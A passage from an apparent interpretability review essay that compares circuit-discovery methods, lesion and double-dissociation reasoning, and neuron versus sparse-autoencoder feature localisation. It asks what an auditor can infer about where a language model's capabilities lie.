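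A correlation between scores doesn't show whether two sets of edges do the same thing. Sun acknowledges that two different circuits may carry out the same procedure, but defends counting them as different, arguing that a model with fewer duplicate mechanisms should generalise better. That may be a reason to prefer such a model, but an auditor also wants to know whether a second circuit contradicts the first or is another version of it.

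### Different membership, same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this directly. In its copying task, the model sees five random words, a target word and ten other words, then the first five words again, and should produce the target. The prompts use words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. The rule is the same in every band, so there is no reason to expect different mechanisms.

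The search method was ACDC, which starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output, removing each edge whose ablation changes the prediction by less than a set threshold. Three searches for each of the five sets of prompts in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.37, compared with 0.39 for two circuits from the same band found with fresh words. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from repeating the search, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence of specialised mechanisms for rare and common words.

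Each circuit usually worked on the other bands' prompts too. In the largest model, circuits scored 88% on average on their own band and 86% on the others. When the researchers repeated the search on one band, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three searches, but the resulting circuits did as well on each other's prompts as on their own.

Another test started from a core of edges found in all five conditions and added edges from one band's circuit. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and by 73.3 points on average on the others, so

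transfer = 73.3 ÷ 75.6 = 0.97

Across the five models, transfer ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the added edges as those found in one condition only. But in every model the gain equals the gap between the core and the full circuit, which suggests that the test added everything outside the core. Many of those edges also occur in the other bands' circuits, which would make the transfer less surprising. The results for whole circuits do not depend on which edges were added in this test.

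However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits found with common words scored 71.7% on rarer words. The rarer-word circuits were larger, which may explain the gap. The gap did not recur on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, where circuits again transferred well.

How an auditor combines the results of repeated searches can matter more than which search they run. In the largest model, the edges found in all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those found in at least three kept nearly all of it. The search sometimes chooses a substitute edge, so accepting only the edges found in every condition would discard some that the circuit needs.

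To check whether the tests could miss real differences, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to use a memorised table. In six models, ablation had already confirmed that the attention heads carried the copying rule and the MLP blocks carried the table rule. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

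The copying study changed only how common the words were. Larger changes to natural prompts do produce circuits that fail on other versions of the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of four tasks in three models, including versions of the indirect object task with a third person or different syntax. Circuits found with EAP-IG on one variant often failed on the other, and for some pairs neither circuit worked on the other's prompts. An auditor therefore can't assume that two circuits are equivalent just because they were found on the same named task, and has to run each on the other's prompts.

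Searches that disagree about edges may disagree less about components. In a looser test, the copying study restored every output of any component that contributed at least one edge to the five-condition core. This raised the core's accuracy in the largest model by 85 points. The components that all the searches agree on are thus nearly enough for the task, even though the edges they agree on are not. Two auditors would probably agree more if they listed components instead of edges, partly because a list of components is much coarser.

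### Several circuits for one behaviour

When components are redundant, which ones a search keeps can depend on the order in which it tests them. Suppose heads A and B supply the same signal, and either is enough. If the search tests A first, removing it changes nothing because B remains, so the search drops A and must then keep B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found different circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small when they changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer. The circuits had 353 edges on average. Together they contained 608 different edges, of which 174 appeared in every circuit. With EAP, changing only the names in the prompts also changed the circuit.

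They then searched deliberately for alternatives by training a mask over the edges to minimise

loss = errors on the task + λ₁ × circuit size + λ₂ × success of the remaining edges + λ₃ × edges reused from earlier circuits

where the λs set the weight of each term. The search produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each got every example right when all other edges carried zero. They shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so even circuits trained to avoid each other had twice the overlap expected by chance.

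Chen and colleagues argue that both circuits are active in the normal model and support the task independently, but their own figures make this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the same as guessing between the two names. The circuits share 96 edges, so the rest of the second circuit was still in place. If it were an independent route, the model should have kept working, unless the shared edges are essential or other edges interfere. Removing only the first circuit's unshared edges would help decide between these explanations.

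There is also evidence that the circuits share a small core. Only 11 edges appeared in every circuit across 20 searches, but those 11 alone scored over 90%. Three edges scored 86.7%. They run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to head 10.7, and from that head to the output. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using these three, it found no circuit that scored above 80% on the whole task. It succeeded only when they split the task by the order of the names. They conclude that no component is indispensable, but their search did depend on these edges for the task as a whole.

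The three-edge circuit may not solve the task the way the intact model does. Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 lowers the score of names it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives no input that could direct its attention, so it should attend evenly to all positions. It would then lower the score of the repeated name twice and the other name once, leaving the other name with the higher score. If so, the circuit works by counting names, and its success is weak evidence of where the intact model finds the answer.

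Chen and colleagues also found that removing any one of the three edges from the otherwise intact model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is hard to explain, because the edges form a single path and removing any one breaks it. The result needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

The number of alternative circuits researchers find depends on what they require a circuit to reproduce. With Edge Pruning, another method that trains a mask, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 0.06 when the circuits only had to produce the right name. When they had to match the full model's predictions for every token, the lowest overlap was 0.34. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra agreement to edges unrelated to the task. But a circuit that matches the model more closely is also less likely to rely on a shortcut that the model doesn't use.

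*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tests every subset of a small group of neurons, so its results within that group don't depend on a search. One question asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", the model has to identify the main character as Simba. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 MLP neurons with those from a simpler question whose answer is Simba, which usually made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then measured all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each of up to 11 such questions in three models.

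A few neurons were often enough to change the answer, and sometimes two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so. Among questions where the whole group changed the answer, this happened for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. It was more common when the model's initial confidence was low, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data. If a small effect is enough to change an answer, many different sets of components can produce it.

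Even if two auditors found the same components, that would not show that the capability lies there. In a second experiment, Yavuz found that zeroing 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 neurons had a similar effect on ten new questions, so another auditor could easily have confirmed the finding. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and showed no sign of carrying information about any particular capital. Li and Subramani's component circuits were also consistent but not specific.

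## If damage is confined to one ability, does that show a separate mechanism?

Suppose an auditor ablates a few heads and the model can no longer add but answers other questions as well as before, and a second auditor replicates the result. They might conclude that the model has a separate mechanism for addition and that these heads are part of it. Neuropsychologists have argued about this kind of inference for decades, because they learn about the mind from people who have lost some abilities to brain damage and kept others.

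### How lesion studies work

A lesion is damage to part of a brain or, by extension, of a network. When a patient with a lesion does much better on one task than on another, neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation. Two patients with opposite differences form a double dissociation. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives a well-known example from reading. Patient KT read all regular words and invented words correctly but only 47% of irregular words. Patient WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented words. Some researchers concluded that people have two routes for reading, one that looks up whole words and one that applies spelling rules.

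KT's case alone would be weak evidence for two reading routes. Irregular words may be harder to read, so any damage to a single reading system would affect them first. WB's case makes this explanation less plausible, because WB could not read invented words, which KT found easy.

Ablation studies follow the same logic, with sets of components in place of patients. Huang compares copying with arithmetic to look for a single dissociation, which would have the same weakness as the evidence from KT alone.

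### One resource, two tasks

Suppose a network has ten interchangeable units that serve both copying and addition. Copying works perfectly as long as at least four units remain, and otherwise fails. Addition accuracy falls by 10 percentage points with each unit removed. Removing one to six units therefore damages only addition, even though both tasks use the same units.

| Ablation (invented figures) | Units left | Accuracy on copying | Accuracy on addition |
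|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| X removes five units | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| Y removes seven units | 3 | 0% | 30% |

Ablation X halves accuracy on addition and leaves copying intact. Ablating any five units would have produced this single dissociation, because addition is more sensitive to mild damage. After ablation Y, the network does better on addition than on copying. An auditor who compared the two tasks after each ablation would see a double dissociation, and might call X's units the addition circuit and Y's units the copying circuit.

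Bullinaria discusses this pattern as a "resource artefact". An auditor can detect it by comparing the two ablations on each task. Y harms both tasks more than X does, as we would expect if Y just removes more of the same resource. If performance on every task falls as the resource shrinks, a single resource can't produce a result where X harms addition more than Y does and Y harms copying more than X does.

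The specificity gap is based on this comparison, but averaging it over tasks can hide the problem. In the example, the gap is 100 − 0 = 100 points for copying and 50 − 70 = −20 points for addition. The average is 40 points, even though the network has no specialised parts. An auditor should check the gap for each task separately. Ablating circuits of equal size would have prevented the error here. In a real model it only reduces the risk, because components are not interchangeable and two sets of the same size can remove different amounts of a shared resource.

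A matched control also helps. Removing random heads from the same layers did not reduce Pythia's performance on Xu's greater-than task, so general fragility in those layers cannot explain the large loss from removing the chosen heads.

Bullinaria's simulations suggest that tasks involving irregular and rare items are likely to be fragile. He trained a network with 100 hidden units (the units between input and output) on regular items, which follow a consistent rule, and irregular ones, which do not. Some items appeared 20 times as often as others. When he removed connections, the regular and frequent items survived more damage than the irregular and rare ones. Removing hidden units or shrinking all the weights had a similar effect. The network learned the regular and frequent items first, and by the end of training they were furthest from the point where an answer becomes wrong, so it took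 more damage to make them fail.

By the same reasoning, an ability that a language model has only just acquired may be among the first to fail after almost any ablation. A dangerous skill at the edge of what a model can do could easily be this fragile, and an ablation that removed only that skill would then be weak evidence of where the skill was located.

### Opposite deficits without separate modules

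Ruling out a resource artefact doesn't establish that each task has a separate mechanism. Plaut (*Double dissociation without modularity*, 1995) found a double dissociation in a network that he describes as having no separable components. The network, from Plaut and Shallice (*Deep dyslexia*, 1993), pronounces written words via their meaning. As Bullinaria describes it, 32 units represent letters, 98 represent features of meaning and 61 represent sounds, with small layers of hidden units between them. Ten "clean-up" units exchange signals with the meaning units and pull a rough meaning towards one the network has learned. The network was trained on 40 words.

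Removing connections between the letters and the hidden units mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. Patients can show either pattern. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

Abstract and concrete words pass through the same network, although the usual inference would be that they have separate modules. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Commentary on Thomas*, explain the different effects of damage by the number of features in a word's meaning. Concrete words have more features, so they make better use of the clean-up loop and depend less on the direct connections. The loop and the direct connections have different functions, but neither is specialized for reading abstract or concrete words.

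An auditor could make a similar mistake with a language model. Suppose ablating one set of heads harms performance on chemistry questions more than on history questions, and ablating another set does the reverse. The first set might handle rare technical words, and the second might keep track of names and dates. Both sets would be specialised, but the auditor would be wrong to call them the chemistry circuit and the history circuit.

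Bullinaria replies that his disagreement with Plaut is only about whether to call the two sites modules. Since they contribute differently to the two kinds of word, he finds it unsurprising that damaging them has opposite effects. His own work with Chater had concluded that a fully distributed network, in which every unit contributes a little to every answer, shows only single dissociations. He attributes some earlier double dissociations to networks so small that single units acted as modules. To check for this, he calculates

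contribution ratio = one unit's contribution to an output ÷ the sum of all contributions to that output

If the ratio is far below 1, losing the unit hardly changes the output. When his network had 30 hidden units, many contributions were much larger than the total, which is possible because positive and negative contributions cancel. When it had 100, few contributions were that large. It would be worth checking whole components in the same way, because a model with only 26 MLP blocks may depend heavily on each of them.

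However, Bullinaria also reports a strong double dissociation between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones in a fully distributed network. Frequency protects the irregular items and regularity protects the rare ones, and which effect is stronger depends on the type of damage. Even a large network without modules can therefore produce opposite deficits when the tasks differ in more than one way.

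Opposite deficits can also arise by chance. Plaut found that lesions of the same size varied in their effects, and warned against drawing conclusions from single patients. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, describe apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism as the tails of a bell curve. An auditor who searched hundreds of sets of attention heads for the two with the most opposite effects could also find such a pair by chance. The auditor would need to confirm the result on held-out prompts, as Huang did.

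Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable way to discover the structure of the mind, but he still thinks a particular deficit can count against a particular theory. For example, some network models of reading struggle to explain patients who can read whole words but not invented ones. This seems a sensible standard for ablation too. A pattern of damage is more useful for testing a specific proposal about what some heads do than for working out which mechanisms the model has.

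### A transistor that only one game needs

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. In a simulation, they removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the processor could still start each of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

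| Effect of removing the transistor | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| No game starts | 1,560 | 44% |
| One or two games fail | 385 | 11% |

The last row follows by subtraction. Some of these transistors stopped only one game, but Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to draw the standard inference that the processor contains Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors. Transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and none is specialised for a game. Presumably a transistor stops only one game when that game's code uses an operation that the other two games never use.

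This case is harder to dismiss than the invented example with ten units, because the damage is complete and repeatable and no shared resource explains it. The error comes from testing only three games. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs among those three might be essential to hundreds of other programs, and Jonas and Kording doubt that its apparent role would generalise. Specificity always depends on which tasks are compared. Li and Subramani used six, so even a large gap in their study would not have shown whether a seventh task needed the same components.

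Each game in Jonas and Kording's experiment uses many operations at once, and they suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can often come closer to this by writing prompts that vary in only one respect. Jonas and Kording also accept that removing larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, although they wouldn't call the result understanding.

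An auditor may not need to understand the processor in their sense. If the aim is to stop Donkey Kong from running, removing one of the transistors linked to the game works. But the auditor would not know what else the processor had lost, and could not assume that a different version of the game would fail too.

### Lesioned language models

Three 2026 studies borrowed more directly from neuropsychology by asking whether ablation can give language models something like aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Speech in Broca's aphasia is halting and ungrammatical, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but makes little sense. If damage to different parts of a model reliably produced these two patterns, that would be a double dissociation between grammar and meaning.

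Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one attention or MLP matrix of one layer, in five models with about 1 billion parameters. They used another language model to label symptoms in 112,426 outputs. Damage to MLP blocks produced relatively more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while damage to attention produced relatively more problems with fluency and phonology.

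The contrast remained when Roll and colleagues compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, so it isn't just that one kind of lesion does more damage. But it was small: at least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage, and the overall distance between the two symptom profiles was 3.7 percentage points. The distance rose to 8.1 points when they zeroed whole matrices. This is evidence that attention and MLP blocks contribute differently to language, as their design would lead us to expect. But both kinds of damage cause both kinds of symptom, so the results are not evidence of a separate mechanism for fluency.

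The damage also did not reproduce the human syndromes. Of the texts that human experts had labelled, 50 of the 306 from people matched the template for a classical syndrome, but none of the 255 from language models did. The lesioned models were much more likely to repeat themselves in a loop. In a model with 7 billion parameters, ablating a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. They trained copies of OLMo and its mixture-of-experts relative, OLMoE, on transcripts of people with each type of aphasia. They then ranked single MLP neurons in OLMo, and whole experts in OLMoE, by how strongly the training signal involved them. In the original models, they overwrote up to 2% of these parts (about 20 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts) with random weights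 and measured the damage with a text version of a clinical test.

These targeted lesions lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size. In OLMo, the "Broca" and "Wernicke" lesions did about the same damage. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion did more, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues take the difference as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are more modular.

The score cannot support that conclusion, however, because it adds up speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. A lesion that lowers the total faster than another may only be a larger lesion of the same kind, like ablation Y in the invented example. To show a dissociation, each lesion would have to do more harm than the other on at least one subtest. The main evidence for different kinds of deficit is a set of replies to "How are you today?", which is too little to rely on. Parts ranked in the same way on transcripts of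 healthy speakers would be a better control than random parts, because training on any text may involve parts that all language needs.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports the most deliberate search for selective damage. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish between healthy speech, several types of aphasia and the garbled text that broken models produce. They then looked for attention heads to ablate.

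1. Ablate each head alone while the model tells the story of Cinderella or explains how to make a sandwich, and rank the heads by how much the answer resembles the target type of aphasia.
2. Ablate heads together, adding them in this order, until the classifier gives the target a probability above 0.5.
3. Restore every head that the lesion can do without, so that restoring any one of those left would bring the probability back to 0.5 or below.

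The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. In one case, Llama-2-13B with 101 heads ablated produced only fragments of the Cinderella story but still answered that it knew the story. Answering "yes" is far easier than telling a story, so general damage could also produce this single dissociation, even though it looks like a loss of speech with knowledge intact.

For the same model and task, the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. Across all pairs, they shared about three times as many heads as chance would predict. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made it more Wernicke-like too (median rank correlation 0.93). The aphasia-like answers usually depended on removing all the heads in a lesion together. Restoring a single head usually ended the aphasia-like answer, but the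 result was garbled text in 80% of these cases and normal speech in only 13%.

The type of damage did not carry over to new prompts. When the researchers gave models with Broca or Wernicke lesions the other narrative task and five further writing prompts, only 1 of 184 scored answers showed the intended type. The lesioned models were still generally impaired, answering a median of 4 of 15 short questions correctly, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. The selectivity was therefore mostly limited to the one answer that the search had optimised. An auditor who looked only at that answer would have reported two distinct deficits, with a list of heads for each.

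### Improving one ability

Damage is easy to cause and has many possible explanations, but improvement is harder to produce by accident because disrupting a model rarely makes it better at mathematics. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) report that changing only selected parts of a model raised its score on mathematical word problems by 11.4 percentage points, with little effect on other benchmarks.

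Their method starts with two solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. They feed the model more and more of one solution, one token at a time, and let it finish the rest. The token that changes the final answer from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, is the pivotal one. They then search for parts of the model that favour the better token at that point, by doubling the outputs of selected parts and minimising

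loss = −(logit of the better token − logit of the worse token) + λ × number of parts selected

where λ again sets the preference for small sets. The parts are single MLP neurons and the separate matrices within attention heads, which are finer than whole components. Finally, they train only the selected parts for 50 steps. For comparison, they also ran the same training with every part free to change.

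| Model | Share of parts selected | Gain in mathematics, selected parts only | Gain in mathematics, all parts | Worst change on another benchmark (selected / all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.17% | 7.4 points | 6.8 points | −0.3 / −0.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.59% | 11.4 | 12.1 | 0.0 / +0.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B Instruct | 0.44% | 4.4 | 4.2 | −0.6 / −0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 0.25% | 5.5 | 6.7 | −0.1 / −0.6 |

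The method modified between 0.13% and 1.59% of the parts, depending on the run, although the abstract says "as little as" 1.59%. The 0.13% run was on Gemma 2 9B, which gained 4.1 points.

Training all the parts gave almost the same gains as training only the selected ones, with equally small side effects, so this is not good evidence that mathematical reasoning depends on a small and fairly separate part of each model. The improvement was selective mainly because the training examples were. Restricting training to the selected parts did reduce side effects in one run that used a cruder way of finding the pivotal token. In that run, training all parts of Gemma 2 9B lowered its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, by 4.0 points, while training only the selected parts lowered it by 0.4. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the same restriction reduced the gain in mathematics from 9.1 points to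 2.9.

Selective improvement shows that changing a small set of parts is enough to make a model better at a task without making it noticeably worse at others, which selective damage cannot show. The improvement also rules out the explanation that the parts only seemed to matter because the task was fragile or the replacement values were disruptive. An auditor might reasonably infer that the parts have some influence over whether the model reasons correctly.

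But the ability may not have been in those parts beforehand. Training can give a part a new function, or teach it to compensate for an error elsewhere. Even without training, accuracy can rise when researchers remove parts that were getting in the way, as Xu did with heads that interfered with variable binding. The case is stronger when researchers predict the improvement from what a part does, as Merullo and colleagues did when they redirected the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium.

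An improvement confined to one task can also come from a resource that several tasks share. In the invented network, ablation X left copying at 100% and addition at 50%. Restoring two of the five missing units would raise addition to 70% and leave copying unchanged, although the units serve both tasks. A model that became better at following several steps of reasoning might likewise improve at word problems but hardly at all on TriviaQA, which mostly tests factual knowledge. Prakash and colleagues note that most of the models' mistakes were in logic rather than arithmetic, so the change may not be specific to mathematics. Logic puzzles and programming problems would be a harder test of specificity than general knowledge questions. Before crediting the selected parts, an auditor would also want to know that training a random set of the same size helps less.

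## Do neurons, features or weights localise better than components?

Most of the ablations so far removed whole attention heads or MLP blocks. An MLP block holds thousands of neurons, so two tasks could use entirely different neurons in the same block, and ablating the block would still make both fail. Ablating smaller parts could separate the tasks, so researchers have tried single neurons, features that a second network extracts from the model's activations, and pieces of the weight matrices. Neurons and features are much more specific to a task than components are, but the ones that matter change from prompt to prompt.

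### Three features in two numbers

Even small parts may not separate two tasks completely, because a network can represent more features (properties of the input, such as whether a word is a colour) than it has numbers to represent them with. Researchers call this superposition.

Suppose part of a network has only two numbers for three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

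A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a feature is present, the network adds that feature's direction to the stored pair of numbers. To read the feature back, a later part of the network multiplies each number in the pair by the matching entry of the feature's direction, adds the two products and replaces a negative sum with zero.

| Features present | Ablation | Stored pair | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
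|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | None | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | None | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | First number set to 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | First number set to 0 | (0, 0.87) | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | Second number set to 0 | (−0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The scheme works perfectly when one feature is present and fails when all three are, so it suits features that rarely occur together. Each number helps encode more than one feature. Ablating the first number destroys A and weakens B and C by a quarter, while ablating the second leaves A intact but makes B and C indistinguishable.

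To remove A alone, a researcher could measure how strongly A is present and subtract that much of A's direction. If only B is present, the measurement for A is 0, so this subtracts nothing and leaves B intact. Ablating features can therefore be more precise than ablating numbers. It works less well when A and B occur together, because the measurement for A is then only half what it should be. The researcher also has to know the directions, which are hard to find in a real model.

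Li and Subramani suggest that superposition is one reason circuits overlap. If two tasks use different features in the same head or MLP block, both circuits will include that head or block.

A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is "polysemantic". The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is only one possible explanation for this. For example, if two neurons represent two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both features affect both neurons, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

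### Neurons are specific but inconsistent

Li and Subramani repeated their experiment with single MLP neurons instead of components. The table shows the results averaged over their six tasks. The necessity figures again come from zero ablation.

| Model | Necessity, EAP-IG | Necessity, RelP | Gap in points, EAP-IG (zero / mean ablation) | Gap in points, RelP (zero / mean ablation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
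| Gemma 2 2B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 26.0 / 34.2 | 17.9 / 29.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.41 | 0.50 | 31.4 / 35.6 | 34.0 / 33.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.51 | 0.48 | 19.9 / 32.2 | 17.5 / 26.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.42 | 0.49 | 26.4 / 34.4 | 27.9 / 27.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 43.5 / 44.1 | 36.7 / 36.3 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.50 | 29.4 / 36.1 | 26.8 / 30.7 |

The gap is large in every model, under both attribution methods and both kinds of ablation, whereas most component circuits had gaps near zero. The circuits for different tasks also share almost no neurons, except that the circuits for the two ARC tasks overlap.

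These averages combine tasks with very different results. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the addition neurons removes all of the model's accuracy on addition. CopyColors and the two ARC tasks each lose 55–72% of their accuracy when their own neurons are ablated. Ablating another task's neurons still removes 26–31% of accuracy on these four tasks. The two remaining tasks show no gap between ablating their own neurons and ablating another task's. One is Boolean logic, on which Gemma was already guessing before ablation, and the other is the indirect object task, whose neuron circuit Li and Subramani could remove without reducing accuracy.

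Necessity is easier to interpret for neurons than for components. Gemma's average neuron circuit contains 2,242 of the model's 239,616 neurons, or less than 1%, which leaves plenty for a control of the same size. But many randomly chosen neurons may barely respond to the prompts, which would make them a weak control. Equally active neurons from the same layers would be a stricter control. The specificity gap is less vulnerable to this objection because it compares neurons that an attribution method selected for one task with neurons it selected for others.

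The drawback is that the neurons in a circuit vary widely between prompts. Median reuse, the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, is 3.9% under EAP-IG and 4.5% under RelP when a neuron must recur in half of the prompts to count as part of the task's circuit. When it must recur in 85%, reuse is effectively zero and necessity falls from about 51 points to between 5 and 19. Li and Subramani find no neurons that recur in every prompt.

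Despite these low figures, the recurring neurons appear far more often than chance would predict. The circuit for one prompt in Gemma contains about 24,000 neurons. If each prompt's 10% were chosen at random, a neuron would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 prompts' circuits, and practically none would reach the 500 needed to enter the task's circuit. Reuse also counts every neuron in a prompt's circuit equally, however little it contributes. A few thousand recurring neurons can therefore make up a small part of each prompt's circuit and still matter a lot to the task, and the ablations show that they often matter this much.

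The attribution method still affects the result. Neuron-level circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP for the same task overlap by only 0.16 on average, and the overlap exceeds 0.3 only for addition. Two auditors who used different methods would therefore list mostly different neurons, as they would with components.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to express each of a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a larger learned set. In the example with three features, a successful autoencoder would recover the directions A, B and C. Researchers usually call the learned directions features, though some may not correspond to anything the model represents.

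Li and Subramani used published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, one for the residual stream after each layer, with 425,984 features in total. They write the stream as

activation = sum of (strength of each feature × its direction) + error

where the error is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. They compute the error on the intact model and hold it fixed, so the model gives its usual answers until they set a feature's strength to zero. The error accounts for between 6% and 53% of the variance, depending on the layer. Ablating features leaves this part in place, so some of the information that a task needs may survive.

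| Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap, as a share of baseline accuracy | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average reuse | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Reuse on addition | 4% | 41% |
| Average number of parts in a task's circuit | 2,242 | 226 |

Features are about as specific as neurons, and the gaps for individual tasks differ by at most 8 points. Features are more consistent on average, mostly because of the addition task. Across the other five tasks, average reuse is about 13% for features and 10% for neurons. When Li and Subramani required a feature to recur in 75% of prompts, no task's reuse exceeded 8.4%. On the three tasks they tried, autoencoders with four times as many features gave similar reuse.

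Feature circuits have a tenth as many parts as neuron circuits, partly because of how the method selects them. For neurons, Li and Subramani take the top 10% of all neurons for each prompt. For features, they take the top 10% of only the 1,100 to 3,100 or so that differ between the clean and corrupted prompts. A fairer comparison would test whether ablating the 226 highest-ranked neurons for each task does as much damage as ablating the 226 features.

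In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this advantage isn't real. They report that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they built an attribution method that traces circuits directly between neurons. If this holds generally, an auditor can avoid the error term and doesn't have to train an autoencoder for every layer. Li and Subramani's other four models would need more than a hundred autoencoders in total.

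But sparsity concerns how many parts a behaviour needs, and a small circuit can consist of parts that every other behaviour also needs. Li and Subramani's gaps are therefore more relevant evidence for an auditor, and they do not favour features over neurons.

### Stable or specific

An auditor who wants to disable addition would ideally have a list of parts that addition always uses and nothing else does. Component circuits are stable, but other tasks also depend on them. Ablating neuron or feature circuits does less damage to other tasks, but these circuits omit most of the parts that an attribution method picks out for any given prompt.

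The auditor could lengthen the list to include every neuron that appears in at least one prompt's circuit. If each circuit were an independent random 10% of the model's neurons, ten prompts would cover 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of them. The real share would be smaller because some neurons recur across prompts, but a list built from hundreds of prompts could easily become as unspecific as a list of MLP blocks.

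Low reuse is a bigger problem for monitoring a skill than for disabling it. Ablating only the recurring neurons reduced Gemma's accuracy on addition to zero, so an auditor may still be able to disable a skill on prompts like those tested. But an alarm attached to the recurring neurons might miss a prompt on which the model relies on other neurons.

Li and Subramani suggest that a circuit might be better described as a "soft" set whose members vary with the input. They also note that larger models might have room for circuits that are both stable and distinct. The largest model they studied has 4 billion parameters. The neuron results, like the component results, come from tasks with one-token answers.

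### Groups of features

A single feature may be too small a unit, but a group of features that activate together might represent something an auditor would recognise. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for such groups in Gemma 2 2B.

1. Run a prompt, such as one asking for the capital of China, and keep the features that are among the five most active in their layer at any token.
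2. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their strengths have a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of the prompt.
3. Discard features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text.
4. Treat each set of linked features that remains as a group, ablate it and measure how much the model's predictions change.

Deng and colleagues then chose, partly by hand, the groups that seemed to represent a concept such as China or a relation such as "capital of". They tested these groups on three tasks: recalling facts about countries, translating English words, and changing verbs, for example to the past tense or an antonym. The intact model answered every question correctly. The table gives its accuracy after ablation.

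| Groups ablated | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

For results within one task, Deng and colleagues left out questions that overlapped with the ablated concept and relation, so the whole table measures unwanted damage. Groups for country facts and translation cause little damage, but groups for verbs harm translation as much as they harm other verb questions.

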